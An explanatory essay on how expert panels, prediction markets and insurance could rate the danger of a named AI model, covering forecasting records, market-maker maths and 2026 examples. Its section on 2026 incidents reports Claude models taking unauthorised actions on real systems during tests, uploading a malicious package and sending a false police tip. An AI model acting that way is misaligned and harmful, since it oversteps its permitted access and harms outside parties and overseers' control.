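On a different kind of question, how quickly models would improve, forecasters have mostly erred in the opposite direction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, and tried to change each other's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to the AI progress that then happened:

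| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

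The superforecasters did worse than the experts here, the reverse of the result in the laboratory trial. The four outcomes are far from independent because they all resulted from the same improvements in language models, so they are weaker evidence than four separate failures would be. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

The tournament's results also support combining people's forecasts. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, which is a large gain. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Even the median did not beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. A panel on AI risk will face many similar questions, so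 its organiser should probably compute the trend first and then ask the experts why the outcome might differ.

Forecasters with a shorter horizon and a strong interest in AI did better. Epoch AI analysed a survey of 421 people, mostly readers of the newsletter AI Digest, who forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. They were not a selected panel, but most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every job would lead to an extremely bad outcome. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best model reached 40.7%. Their forecasts were also nearly exact for a benchmark of machine-learning research and slightly too high for one of software repairs. Their largest benchmark error was on Cybench, the set of hacking exercises, where they expected 62% and models reached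 82%.

The same survey asked whether the risk levels in OpenAI's safety framework, which run from low to critical, would rise during the year. This may be the nearest thing to a forecast of a danger rating. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity and 65% for model autonomy rising from low to medium, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons rising from medium to high. All three levels rose, and OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion. The Brier score for the three medians is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Three questions are too few to judge anyone, but the biggest miss was on weapons, the most dangerous category. Many respondents had not expected models to give meaningful help to non-experts.

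These questions resolved on OpenAI's own decisions, and OpenAI could raise the biological level to high without anyone having built a weapon. Someone could therefore forecast a company's ratings perfectly and still know little about the harm its models will do.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs monthly surveys of a standing panel of computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and members of the public, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Most of the panel's questions concern 2030 or later, but several of its forecasts for 2026 are already out of date. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of hard programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached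 33% soon after the survey closed on 20 December 2025.

In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the length of software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI models would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters. METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview before the survey closed. The experts expected 8-hour tasks by 2030 and the superforecasters by 2028, so the superforecasters are no longer the more cautious group on every question about AI.

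Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared more of these forecasts with events. Todd, a panel member, had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most other members' forecasts. Models had reached 94% by September. In a separate survey in December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of those problems in September 2026. Superforecasters also underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. But Todd notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on employment or economic output yet.

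### Why the errors point in opposite directions

Forecasters underestimated how fast benchmark scores would rise but overestimated how much models would help beginners in the laboratory. The same people can make both errors, because a model's benchmark score is only weakly related to how much it helps people complete actual work.

Part of the gap arises because specialists write the questions in most biology benchmarks, using the right terms and including the relevant details. Hong and colleagues point out that a beginner may not know what to ask, and may not notice when an answer is wrong. In their trial, 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded a photograph of their work, which the models could have used to diagnose a problem. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because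 sterile technique is easier to copy from a video than from text.

Models help beginners far more when the task is done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that people with limited training could perform at or above expert level with a model's help. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) discusses the laboratory trial alongside a study of eight sets of computer-based tasks, in which beginners with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

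The other part of the gap comes from multiplying probabilities, which compounds errors about each step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a beginner has a 60% chance of finishing the first of three tasks, 20% for the second and 50% for the third. The chance of finishing all three is 6%. A model that helps only with the first task, raising that chance to 75%, brings the total to 7.5%. A forecaster who hears that the model beats experts on benchmarks might assume that it raises every chance by half, to 90%, 30% and 75%. The total would then be about 20%, close to what the panel predicted for the group with models. If the model improved the other two chances that much but didn't help with the second task, the total would be 13.5%.

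The trial's own participants made this mistake too. Between the second and eighth weeks, those without access to the models became more convinced that the models would have helped them, while those with access became less convinced that the models had helped.

A panel that rates a finished model doesn't have to predict its benchmark scores, because the company has already measured them. But it does have to judge what those scores mean in practice, which the forecasters in the trial got wrong. The scores are also becoming less useful for this judgment. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks in biology benchmarks are no longer informative, although some of the hardest still separate newer models from older ones. Underestimating progress matters more when a panel helps set a capability threshold, since models may cross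 it years before the safeguards are ready.

### What happened to a forecast of epidemic risk

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, which tied capabilities directly to a probability of harm. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters for the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%. The institute then asked how the answer would change in 13 scenarios in which AI models had reached some stated capability. For several of these, the median expert's estimate rose to 1.5%. The generalists gave similar answers.

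In one scenario, a model would match the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which consists of questions about experiments that have gone wrong. The median respondent did not expect this until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then had human teams take the test and found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached that level in April 2025. Models had probably also met a second condition, strong performance on long written questions about creating biological threats. Respondents thought most of the capabilities in the study would arrive between 2030 and 2040.

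Other scenarios concerned what people could do. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise influenza virus. Active Site's trial gives no sign that mid-2025 models were close to enabling this, since only about 5% of the participants with access to models completed even its simplified core tasks.

Taken literally, the study implies that the experts' estimate is now about 1.5%, because at least one of the conditions for that higher figure has been met. But when Parry and colleagues surveyed their 77 forecasters several months after o3 had passed the virology test, the median risk they gave for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. The panels and definitions were not identical, as the later survey also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. Even so, if passing the test had multiplied the risk by five, the later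 estimate would probably have been at least somewhat higher.

There are at least two possible explanations. Experts may have taken the test less seriously, as often happens with AI benchmarks, once a model had passed it and no epidemic had followed. Or the 1.5% may have included more than the effect of the capability. Someone who expects a feat to take ten years, and is asked to imagine it happening next year, is also imagining much faster progress in AI generally, so part of the increase would reflect that progress. A company that used the 1.5% to set a capability threshold would be treating all of it as the effect of passing one test.

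The study's findings on safeguards are more encouraging. In the influenza scenario, the median expert's estimate of the risk fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies prevented users from getting round their models' restrictions and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the full paper, also states that mitigation could bring the risk almost back to the baseline. If the experts are right, a model's danger rating depends about as much on its deployment as on the model itself. But these estimates are also conditional, and nobody has tested them either.

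### How far apart experts are on rare harm

Forecasters in Parry and colleagues' first survey disagreed widely about the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Their median estimate was 0.3%, but the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% (1 in 20,000) to 1% (1 in 100), a 200-fold range. If a regulator set a limit of 0.1% a year, the median would be three times the limit, while at least a quarter of the panel would put the risk at a twentieth of the limit or less. These estimates also cover the total risk from every human cause, including laboratory accidents. To rate one AI model, experts would also have to judge how much of that risk it adds, and they may disagree about that just as widely.

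Even the most accurate forecasters disagreed widely about the probability of the outbreak. Parry and colleagues selected the 15 people (10 superforecasters and 5 biosecurity experts) who had been most accurate on 12 questions about the trial. The group's median estimate for the outbreak was 0.18%, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%.

Learning the trial's result changed the forecasts only slightly. Of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey after seeing it, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a future trial in which 25% of the group with models succeeded and only 5% of the others did, the median rose to 0.7%. The forecasters evidently saw this kind of trial as relevant, but thought an outbreak depends on much besides a beginner's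 laboratory skill.

The range of estimates was also much narrower in the second survey. The trial's result may explain this, but the forecasters had also seen one another's answers, and Dalkey's Delphi panels converged after such feedback whether or not they were right. The wider field has not reached agreement either. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, October 2026) draws on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that beginners' lack of practical skill is a weak protection against misuse, because the simplest route to harm needs only basic techniques.

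The outcome in 2028 will probably not show who was right. If no large outbreak happens, a forecaster who put the chance of one at 0.005% will have given the actual outcome 99.995%, and one who said 1% will have given it 99%. The evidence would favour the first by a factor of only 1.01, and both would have almost perfect Brier scores. An outbreak would favour the second by 200 to 1, but a society that uses ratings to prevent catastrophes can't wait for one to learn which rater to trust. Investigators might also never agree on whether humans had caused the outbreak.

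Forecasters build up a record much faster on benchmarks, revenue and trial results than on catastrophes. The 2022 tournament was partly designed to test whether those who do well on such questions should also be believed about catastrophes. On its 38 resolved questions, the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero. The most accurate forecasters were, as a group, neither more nor less worried than the rest, so their record is not yet a reason to prefer a high estimate to a low one.

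## How would a market put a price on one model's danger?

The organiser of an expert panel has to choose a rule for combining answers that may differ a hundredfold. In a market, trading combines traders' beliefs into a price, which settles where the amounts people want to buy and sell are equal. How much each person's belief counts depends on how much money they have and how they like to bet.

### From beliefs to a price

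Suppose the five experts from the earlier example trade a contract on one model, and they put the chance that it pays out at 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 3% and 10%. Each has $1,000. If they size their bets to make their money grow fastest over many such bets, the price settles at 2.9%, the arithmetic mean of their beliefs. Richer traders move the price more. If the most worried expert had $6,000 instead, the price would be 6.4%.

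Other attitudes to risk produce other prices, and *Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets* (2022) examines this relationship mathematically. If the five traders are equally averse to risk and their wealth doesn't affect how much they bet, the price settles at the geometric mean of their odds, 1.0%. If they stake everything whenever the price looks wrong, it rises to 10%, the belief of the most worried trader. At 3 cents, that trader's $1,000 would buy about 33,000 contracts, and the sellers would have to put up 97 cents for each one. The four sceptics have only $4,000 between them, so they can't hold the price down. With a risk threshold of 2%, the same five beliefs would allow a release in one of these three markets and block it in the other two.

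Prices of rare events also tend to be too high because betting against them ties up money. Anyone who sells a contract at 1 cent has to deposit the other 99 cents until it ends. If a savings account pays 4% a year and the exchange pays no interest, a trader who is sure the chance is 0.1% has no reason to sell a one-year contract for less than about 3.9 cents. A price of 3 cents may therefore mean that traders believe the risk is 3%, or just that nobody finds it worthwhile to correct the price.

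Money can also be worth more in one outcome than in the other. A hospital that fears a cyberattack might pay 5 cents for a contract that it expects to pay out 3 cents on average, because the payout would arrive when it needed cash. But winners might be unable to collect after a severe enough catastrophe, and that risk would lower the price. Hanson (2003) writes in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* that people who elicit probabilities don't usually consider such effects a big problem in practice. They probably matter more for a contract on a disaster than for one on printer sales.

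### A market maker that always trades

An ordinary market also needs at least two people who want to trade. Hanson describes a case where a single trader has information about an event and all the others are aware that they have none. Nobody will take the other side of the informed trader's bet, so the price never reflects the information. A market on the danger of one AI model could easily have this problem.

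Hanson's solution is an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and moves it after each trade, at a possible loss borne by a sponsor. It builds on an older way of paying a single forecaster, the logarithmic scoring rule, under which the payment depends on the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. In Hanson's version, anyone can replace the market's current probability *p* with a new one, *q*, and receives the difference between the two scores:

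if the event happens: *b* × ln(*q* / *p*)

if it does not: *b* × ln((1 − *q*) / (1 − *p*))

A trader who raises the probability gains if the event happens and loses if it doesn't. A trader who cares only about expected profit does best by setting the new probability, *q*, to what they believe. Each trader in effect pays off the one before, so the sponsor pays only for the total movement from the first probability to the last, however many people trade. The sponsor chooses *b*, which sets how much money it takes to move the probability.

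Traders don't see logarithms. They see a price per contract, which comes from a *cost function*. *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (2016) gives the version for a single yes/no contract. When traders have bought *s* contracts in total,

C(*s*) = *b* × ln(1 + e^((*s* + *a*)/*b*))

where *a* sets the starting price. Someone who buys *n* more contracts pays C(*s* + *n*) − C(*s*). The current price is the slope of this function, a relationship that *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (2012) states for market makers of this kind in general. Buying enough contracts to raise the price from *p* to *q* costs *b* × ln((1 − *p*) / (1 − *q*)), which is exactly what the trader loses under the scoring rule if the event does not happen.

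If the price starts at *p*₀, the sponsor can lose at most *b* × ln(1/*p*₀) if the event happens and *b* × ln(1/(1 − *p*₀)) if it doesn't. For a market that starts at 50%, both limits are about 0.69 × *b*.

A contract could pay $1 if, within twelve months of Fable 5's general release, criminals use the model in a cyberattack that causes at least $1 billion in damage. If the sponsor sets *b* at $10,000 and starts the price at 1%, it can lose up to $46,052 if such an attack happens and up to $101 if none does. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) shows how to calculate the sponsor's maximum expected loss if the starting probability is right, which is $560 in this case.

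The table shows what traders could win or lose by moving the price, with a 50% contract for comparison.

| Price move | Most the trader can lose | Most the trader can gain | Expected gain if the new price is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 3% | $204 | $10,986 | $132 |
| 1% to 0.1% | $23,026 | $90 | $67 |
| 50% to 60% | $2,231 | $1,823 | $201 |

A security researcher who discovered that the risk was 3% rather than 1% could expect to earn $132 by trading on it, which would not pay for a day's work. To raise that to $10,000, the sponsor would have to increase *b* to about $760,000 and accept a possible loss of $3.5 million. *LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information* argues that *b* should reflect how important the question is. It also points out that the sponsor pays for information that then becomes public. That is a reason for a government or industry body to sponsor the market,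 since a single company would be paying for information its rivals get free.

The trader who thinks the risk is only 0.1% fares worse, because they would have to deposit $23,026 for a year to gain at most $90, a return of 0.4%. The market maker guarantees that someone will take the other side of a trade, but it doesn't remove the upward bias in the prices of rare events. An exchange could reduce that bias by paying interest on deposits. The small sums in the table are also relevant to how little it could cost someone to distort the price.

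### Three contracts on the same model

The contract on Fable 5 pays out if a real-world incident occurs. A sponsor could instead base the payout on the result of a later test or the verdict of a later panel. The prices of these three contracts would measure different things even if every trader were perfectly informed.

An incident contract comes closest to the harm itself. But it pays only if someone detects the attack, traces it to the model and publishes the finding before the contract ends. Leaving aside false accusations,

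price = P(harm involving the model) × P(someone detects, traces and reports it in time)

In the earlier example, the chance of a $1 billion attack involving Fable 5 was 3%. If investigators would establish the model's role in 40% of such attacks, the correct price is 1.2%. A company with a risk threshold of 2% would approve the release based on that price, even though the actual 3% risk exceeded its threshold. The price also doesn't isolate the risk added by the model, which was only one percentage point in the example. Isolating that added risk would take conditional contracts, which count only if a stated condition holds, such as the model's release.

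An evaluation contract might pay $1 if the UK AI Security Institute reports by a given date that Fable 5 took over the institute's 32-step simulated network in at least 8 of 10 attempts. The contract could settle within weeks, and a sponsor could run dozens a year, enough to learn whether the prices are reliable. But the price is the probability of a test result, and converting it to a probability of harm requires a risk model. If the institute tested Mythos 5 by mistake, or Fable 5 without its classifiers, the result would apply to a different deployment from the one the contract was meant to assess.

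Tests also become outdated. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that leading benchmarks often stop distinguishing between models within two years. A market also needs someone to run the test. On the forecasting site Metaculus, sandman (2025) asked *Will any frontier model be released in 2029 without a third-party evaluation*. The 49 forecasters gave a 60% chance that a frontier model will come out that year with no outside check for dangerous capabilities. Evaluation contracts on such a model could not be settled.

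A market also adds little to a test whose result the company already has. It would be more useful for slow or expensive evaluations, such as the $1.9 million laboratory trial of beginners. A market price on that trial's result could have guided decisions during the year before anyone knew the result.

A panel contract could pay in proportion to the probability of harm that a named panel states a year after the release. If the panel says 2%, each contract pays 2 cents. Of the three designs, only this one can pay on *added* risk, because a panel can estimate what would have happened without the release. To save the experts' time, the sponsor could convene the panel for one model in ten, chosen at random, and refund the trades on the other nine. It would then have to offer about ten times the reward to keep traders interested.

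But traders in a panel contract make money by predicting the panel, whether or not the panel is right. For the laboratory trial, a market that perfectly predicted the panel's forecast would have put the success rate with AI models at 27%, when the actual rate was 5.2%. A trader who knew that the panel was wrong would profit from knowing it only if the panel was likely to find out before giving its verdict. The price would therefore be most useful for predicting how the experts' view will change as evidence comes in.

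### How the incidents of 2026 would have settled

In 2026 several AI models acted on real systems that their developers had not meant them to touch, so we can check how an incident contract would have worked.

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. On 9 October, Anthropic reported further unintended actions on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. In one of these incidents, which Fortune covered in October, Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip about unsolved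 murders to a Philadelphia police site in July. The police marked the tip as spam and later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

Suppose traders had bet on whether Haiku 4.5 would take an unauthorised action on a government website by the end of August. It did so in July, when it sent a tip to the police, but the people ruling on the contract would have had no way of knowing and would have paid the traders who bet against it. The police presumably couldn't tell that a language model had written the tip, let alone which one. The evidence was in the developer's own records.

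The contract's wording would have caused trouble too. All four break-ins took place in tests, so a contract on harm from a model's general release would not have covered them. Setting a severity threshold would have been just as awkward. Anthropic described the impact of the actions it reported in October as minimal. None of these events would have met a $1 billion threshold, while a contract on any unauthorised action would have paid as much for a spam tip as for a break-in.

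Relying on the developer's disclosure could even penalize openness. Two models might each have a 10% chance of causing a serious incident in the next year. If one developer finds and publishes 80% of its incidents and the other 20%, the correct prices would be 8% and 2%, and the more open company's model would look four times as dangerous. Anthropic reported its own incidents, and a rating system that punished this would give companies a reason to look less hard. The developer's staff would also know about an incident before other traders did.

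A sponsor could fix some of these problems. The contract could cover harm during one year but settle a year later, to allow for late discoveries, although that would tie up traders' deposits for longer. It could also name an independent body with access to the developer's records. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed evaluators who might fill this role. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he wants them to have "employee-like access" inside AI companies and judge safety practices independently. They would still depend on victims outside the company to notice the harm.

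### What people trade now

Several contracts on Polymarket, an exchange where people bet real money on events, concern named AI models. The most relevant ones date from June 2026, when a US government order led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5. The Monexus' *When the model stops* (2026) reports that on 16 June the price implied a 61% chance that American customers would get the model back by 22 June, but they did not. On Orrery, a site that tracks these markets, *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by June 30?* shows that contract trading at 41 cents. Only $5,800 of offers backed that price, and $40 had changed hands in a day. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, one day after the deadline. Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by July 3?* shows that contract rising 75 points in a day to 99 cents.

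These contracts have careful rules. According to Polymarket Explorer's *Claude Fable 5 restored for US customers by…?* (2026), a return that excluded some nationalities would still count, and Anthropic's own information was the main source for settling the contract. The specialist site Orrery lists the US government as the main source for the 30 June contract, so even a specialist site can mislead traders about who settles a bet. A separate contract covered whether the US government would lift its order. According to Polymarket Explorer's *US government rescinds Claude Fable 5 foreigner ban by…?* (2026), a written social media post by President Trump would count, but permission for selected companies would not.

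None of this wording mentions harm. A trader could have bought because they thought the model was safe, or because they thought it was dangerous but expected the government to give way. *Fable's Return and Fallout* also reports that Fable 5 came back with extra safeguards against some cybersecurity requests, so the market was pricing the return of a model with a somewhat different risk.

Another contract asks whether the US government will remove public access to a second Anthropic model in 2026. Orrery's *The market moved* shows it at 31 cents, with $10,400 traded. This may be the closest thing so far to a price on danger, since an alarming discovery could prompt the government to remove access. But the government can also act on weak evidence of danger, as Anthropic argued it had in June. The contract also doesn't specify which model it covers.

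Far more money goes into contracts on which company is ahead. By August 2026, traders had put $8.7 million into the question of who would have the best AI of the year (Celtic, 2026, *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026*). In a smaller example from Orrery's *Resolution Risk*, traders gave Anthropic a 56% chance of leading a public ranking of models for web development at the end of October. Traders also bet on release dates. *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 Release* (Miller, 2026) describes a contract on that model's release that rose from 38% to 100% within a week, as the release was confirmed. A ranking can at least indicate capability, but a model that writes better websites is not necessarily more dangerous.

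Contracts on a company's value are even further from a danger rating, because a company can prosper while its models impose risks on other people. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* drew $319,365 in trades. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* followed a market on Anthropic's future value after the US government labelled the company a "supply chain risk". The market's estimate fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion and recovered within a day or two. Traders were estimating the label's effect on the business.

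Contracts on pauses in training look more promising, since a company might stop because it had found something alarming. On 10 October 2026, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) drew investors' attention to the price and described a pause as a risk to suppliers of chips and data centres. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage, which dates the delay from November to January. The delay therefore came too late for the October contract, which on that evidence should have paid nothing.

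Delaying one model might not have counted as a pause in Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, an earlier play-money market that required a company to pause *all* runs above a certain size for safety reasons, for any length of time. Manifold's *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development* has looser rules, which include halting the training of specific models if safety is the primary reason. Anthropic had also already paused some training by 1 September, after Claude took unauthorised actions (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). That pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, compared it with a similar one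 at OpenAI.

The price of even a well-worded pause contract would be a poor measure of a model's danger. The September pause followed real incidents, but Amodei wrote that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had caused the later delay. A cautious company may pause over a small risk that a reckless one ignores, and the pause may make the next model safer.

None of these contracts prices the danger of a named model, perhaps partly because exchanges are wary of contracts on harm. Polymarket withdrew one on an alleged sexual assault in October, as ABC News' *Polymarket removes contract allowing wagers on fate of Cornell students* (2026) reported.

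### Insurance premiums and catastrophe bonds

Insurers already make money by pricing the risk of harm, and a premium is in some ways a better rating than a price on an exchange. An underwriter can demand confidential documents, inspect a company's safeguards and refuse to quote until the company improves them. An insurer also loses its own money if it underestimates the danger. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) points to cyber insurance, where insurers charge less for good security and turn away companies whose security is too weak.

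An insurer bases its premium on the claims it expects to pay, which can be a small part of the expected harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 1% yearly chance of causing $10 billion in damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If the developer's policy pays up to $500 million, and a court would have a 30% chance of holding the developer liable, the insurer expects to pay 1% × 30% × $500 million, or $1.5 million a year.

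The insurer will charge more than that, because it doesn't like to risk $500 million for a small profit. Tomei and colleagues value a risky investment by its expected return minus a penalty that grows with the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the outcomes vary. Turned round for an insurer, the formula becomes

premium = expected payout + λ × standard deviation of the payout

where λ (lambda) measures the insurer's dislike of risk. The standard deviation here is about $27 million, so with λ at 0.1 the premium would be $4.2 million. Almost two-thirds of it would reflect the insurer's caution, and the whole would still be only about 4% of the expected harm. Without knowing λ, an outsider could not even work back to the chance of a claim.

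A legal cap on liability would have the same effect as the policy limit. If a law capped the developer's liability at $500 million, much as American law caps the liability of nuclear operators, an insurer offering unlimited cover would have no reason to charge for the other $9.5 billion. Even without a cap, the developer can't lose more than it owns, so it has little reason to insure against larger claims. The public bears any loss beyond the cap or the developer's assets. Some harm never leads to a claim, because the victims can't show which model was involved or the damage is spread thinly over millions of people.

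Insurance for AI losses exists, but it is rarely specific to one model. Tomei and colleagues note that ordinary business insurance, such as cyber, professional and media liability, may cover AI losses, and that some companies already sell dedicated AI policies. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began to offer cover, developed by the company Armilla, for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. Other insurers have moved to exclude AI losses. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, has offered clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The premium for a policy with such an exclusion does not reflect the excluded risk, although the exclusion suggests that the insurer finds that risk hard to price.

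Tomei and colleagues explain some of the difficulty of pricing this risk. Insurers can't easily inspect how a model reaches its outputs, and courts have not settled who is liable. Insurers also rely on most of their customers not having a disaster in the same year, but many businesses build on the same few models, so one flaw could bring claims from thousands of customers at once.

A typical policy also covers a company's business for a year, during which the company may change models several times. An insurer could get closer to a rating by quoting the same customer two premiums, one if it uses Fable 5 and one if it doesn't. The difference would be a market estimate of the *added* risk, but only of the part the insurer would have to pay for.

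Catastrophe bonds can cover larger losses. An insurer sells the bond to investors, who receive high interest but lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster happens. Suppose a bond pays 6 percentage points a year more than a safe investment, and investors would lose everything in the disaster. They think the yearly chance of disaster is 2% if they demand three times their expected loss as compensation, or 3% if they demand twice their expected loss. Tomei and colleagues suggest that a market in such bonds for AI may develop after an incident that affects society as a whole.

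If investors lose their money only when an investigator blames Fable 5, the bond's price depends on detection and attribution, as the incident contract's does. The alternative is a *parametric* trigger, based on a quantity that is quick to measure, such as the number of computers that go offline. That quantity may not match the actual losses, a problem called *basis risk*. Tomei and colleagues cite the 2024 CrowdStrike crash as an example. A parametric trigger also needs no proof of cause, so investors would be pricing the risk of any mass outage, including one caused by a faulty update like CrowdStrike's, rather than the danger of one AI model.

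## Which does better when both judge the same items?

Nobody has yet used a market to rate the danger of a named AI model, so there is no market record to compare with a panel's. But researchers have compared the two methods on world events and published scientific findings.

### World events

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament on questions such as whether a world leader would stay in office. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), by Pavel Atanasov and others, describes an experiment run during the tournament by the Good Judgment Project, which won it. The project randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to a prediction market or to *prediction polls*, and both groups forecast the same 261 events over two seasons. People in the polls stated probabilities and received Brier scores. Some worked alone and others in teams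 of up to 15, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*. A prediction poll is in effect an expert panel of volunteers who regularly learn how accurate they have been.

Market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the polled forecasts. But the team polls beat the market once the organisers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then recalibrated the result. Atanasov told Penn Today that skilled forecasters gain influence in a market because successful traders have more to bet with, and that the algorithm did the same for the polls. A company that simply averages its panel's answers therefore loses much of what makes a panel competitive with a market.

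The polls had their biggest advantage at the start of long questions, perhaps because traders prefer bets that pay out soon. A release decision would depend on the price at that stage, on the first day of a year-long question.

Recalibration needs more care. The average of many forecasts tends to be too close to 50%, since each person holds only part of the evidence, so the organisers pushed it outwards:

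*p*′ = *p*^*a* / (*p*^*a* + (1 − *p*)^*a*)

They chose *a* from the results of earlier seasons. In the tournament's last season it was 1.5 for ordinary teams, which turns 70% into 78%, and 1.32 for the best teams. The same formula turns a danger rating of 3% into 0.5% with the first value and 1.0% with the second. Either would move a model from above a risk threshold of 2% to below it. The tournament had hundreds of resolved questions for setting *a*, but nobody has anything similar for serious harm from AI.

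### Choosing people or choosing a mechanism

The organisers also picked out the top 2% of forecasters each season and let them work separately. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) compared these elite forecasters with everyone else on the 136 questions of the last season. It uses a Brier score that runs from 0 to 2. On a yes/no question, this is twice the version used earlier, so always forecasting 50% scores 0.5.

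| | Market | Team poll |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecasters (404 and 430 people) | 0.215 | 0.203 |
| Elite forecasters (122 and 139 people) | 0.173 | 0.156 |

Using elite forecasters improved the score by about 21%, although there were only a third as many of them as ordinary forecasters. The difference between markets and polls was a third of that size and not statistically significant. A simple average of the elite teams' forecasts scored 0.166, which beat the full algorithm applied to the ordinary teams. Two elite teams were enough to beat it, with 24 to 28 people between them, about as many as a company could realistically bring in under a confidentiality agreement.

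Elite forecasters were no better calibrated than the others. Their whole advantage came from giving higher probabilities to the events that happened than to those that didn't. A rater needs the same skill to pick out the dangerous models.

The markets did better here than in the 2017 experiment partly because their design was different. In the earlier experiment people could trade only with one another, but in the last season they traded with Hanson's automated market maker. Atanasov and colleagues compared the two designs in the third season by randomly assigning over 1,300 people to one or the other, using 147 questions. The market maker's prices were more accurate, scoring 0.211 against 0.245 for ordinary trading, and the gap was widest early on and on questions with few traders. A sponsor who wants a market to rate one AI model should probably pay for a market maker.

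The comparison between the two elite groups is less reliable. Most elite forecasters chose their own method or stayed with the one they knew, and 85 of the 107 who had been elite the season before were in the polling group. Also, only the polls were recalibrated. With recalibration, the elite market would have scored 0.161, close to the polls' 0.156.

The finding about people is much firmer, but hard to apply to AI risk. Identifying the elite forecasters took thousands of participants, hundreds of questions and several years. An organiser could select people by how accurately they forecast benchmark results or small incidents, but given the near-zero correlations in the 2022 tournament on existential risks, that might not improve a rating of catastrophic harm.

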